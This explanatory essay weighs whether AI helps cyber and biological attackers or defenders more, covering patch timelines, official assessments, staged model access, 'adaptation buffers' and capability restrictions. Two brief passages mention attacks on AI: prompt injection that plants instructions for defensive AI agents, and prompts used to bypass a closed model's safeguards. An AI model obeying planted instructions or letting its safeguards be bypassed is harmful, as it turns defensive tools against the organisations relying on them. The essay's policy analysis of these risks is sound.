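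AI tools can also hinder repair, as the false reports sent to curl's maintainers showed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that an attacker could hide a new flaw in a patch and hope that an overworked volunteer accepts it. AI agents that defend a network are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text an agent reads. The paper still says that defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run.

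**Time to respond.** AI could leave targets exposed for longer if it speeds up attacks but can't speed up every step of the defense. If both sides became faster by the same factor, the exposure would shrink. Suppose an attacker takes 40 days to exploit a software flaw, and a company takes 50 days to repair it, 20 for technical work and 30 for approval and safe installation. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes all the technical work ten times faster, the attacker needs 4 days and the company needs 32, so the company is exposed for 28. Vaccines have the same problem, since most of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distribution.

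Past recoveries are a better guide to ordinary cyberattacks than to the worst biological attacks. Most cyberattacks so far have been survivable, and companies recovered even from NotPetya and could learn from it. A cyberattack that destroyed many power-grid transformers at once would be much harder to recover from. A pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 might do most of its damage before anyone had a vaccine.

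### What official assessments say

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, leaves open whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more. It says the answer will depend partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding, and what standards AI tools have to meet. An attacker can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails, but hospitals and power companies need proof that a tool is reliable before they use it, and there is no standard way to provide that proof yet.

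They reported that in the attacks seen so far, AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale. Attacks had increased in several categories, but better detection might explain part of the increase. They also reported substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall biological risk.

Later statements have sounded more urgent. At the report's launch, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block such use (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, 2026). They said that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (CBS News, *AI on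 pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*). They also told organizations to use AI in their own defenses, replace old systems and limit access to critical ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is more hopeful, describing a "defender's window" in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI has an interest in this claim because it sells AI tools to defenders. But the claim is compatible with the warnings, because defenders who get the best models first may have an advantage until attackers get them too.

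### Staged access and adaptation buffers

Developers can create such a window by giving a new model to selected defenders before releasing it widely. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a broader version of this idea in 2025. She argued that governments can't permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce each year, so they should use the time before it becomes widely available to prepare. She called this period an "adaptation buffer".

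Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how long such a buffer might be for cyberattacks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, now match the cyber abilities that the leading closed models had four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, and the institute considers it weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests.

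Verizon estimated that organizations repair half of their remaining serious flaws every 55 days. If they kept up that pace, about 21% would be left after four months and 7% after seven, compared with 10% and 2% under last year's buffer of six to ten months. The true shares are probably higher because some old systems never get patches. Even so, defenders can repair many flaws in a few months if they learn about them at the start and begin immediately.

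A buffer of a few months would help much less against a new disease. The fastest vaccine so far took eleven months to reach authorization, and installing better ventilation in a country's schools and offices would take years. So the buffer for biology has to be longer, or people must build the defenses before anyone knows which capability is coming. The gap between open and closed models may also be different in biology.

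The buffer also lasts only as long as the closed models are secure. If criminals can steal a model or use prompts to bypass its safeguards, they don't have to wait for an open one.

### Restricting some capabilities

Restrictions are easier to justify in biology than in computer security, because few people need help making a virus more contagious, while millions of programmers and administrators need help finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad limits on cyber tools could slow defenders, who use many of the same methods as attackers. They also report that the weights of most biological AI tools are already openly available, so restrictions on new models would leave many existing tools in circulation.

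Corsi and colleagues say that controlling access could limit helpful uses as well as harmful ones. For example, the American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models also cut off defenders in allied countries. Restricting only a narrow capability, with exceptions for vetted scientists, would block fewer helpful uses. It would still only delay attackers, so it works best if defenses improve during the delay.

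### When defensive technology makes others less safe

Missile defenses can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and some critics of defensive acceleration fear that AI-assisted defenses could have similar effects. A government that had secretly vaccinated its people could release a contagious disease with less fear of infecting them. One that had secured its own power grid might be more willing to attack someone else's. Research on defenses can also train attackers, and if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, it has already done so.

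The danger of building a defense depends on who the enemy is. Governments don't deter cults or other small groups by leaving their own cities open to infection, so protecting people against such groups upsets no existing deterrent. Between rival governments, a defense is most alarming when only one side has it or when it looks like preparation for an attack. Better ventilation in ordinary buildings is visible, takes years to install and has an obvious peacetime use, while a secret stockpile of vaccine against a disease that no longer exists in nature is harder to explain. Governments can reduce suspicion by sharing vaccines and software patches with their rivals, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox.
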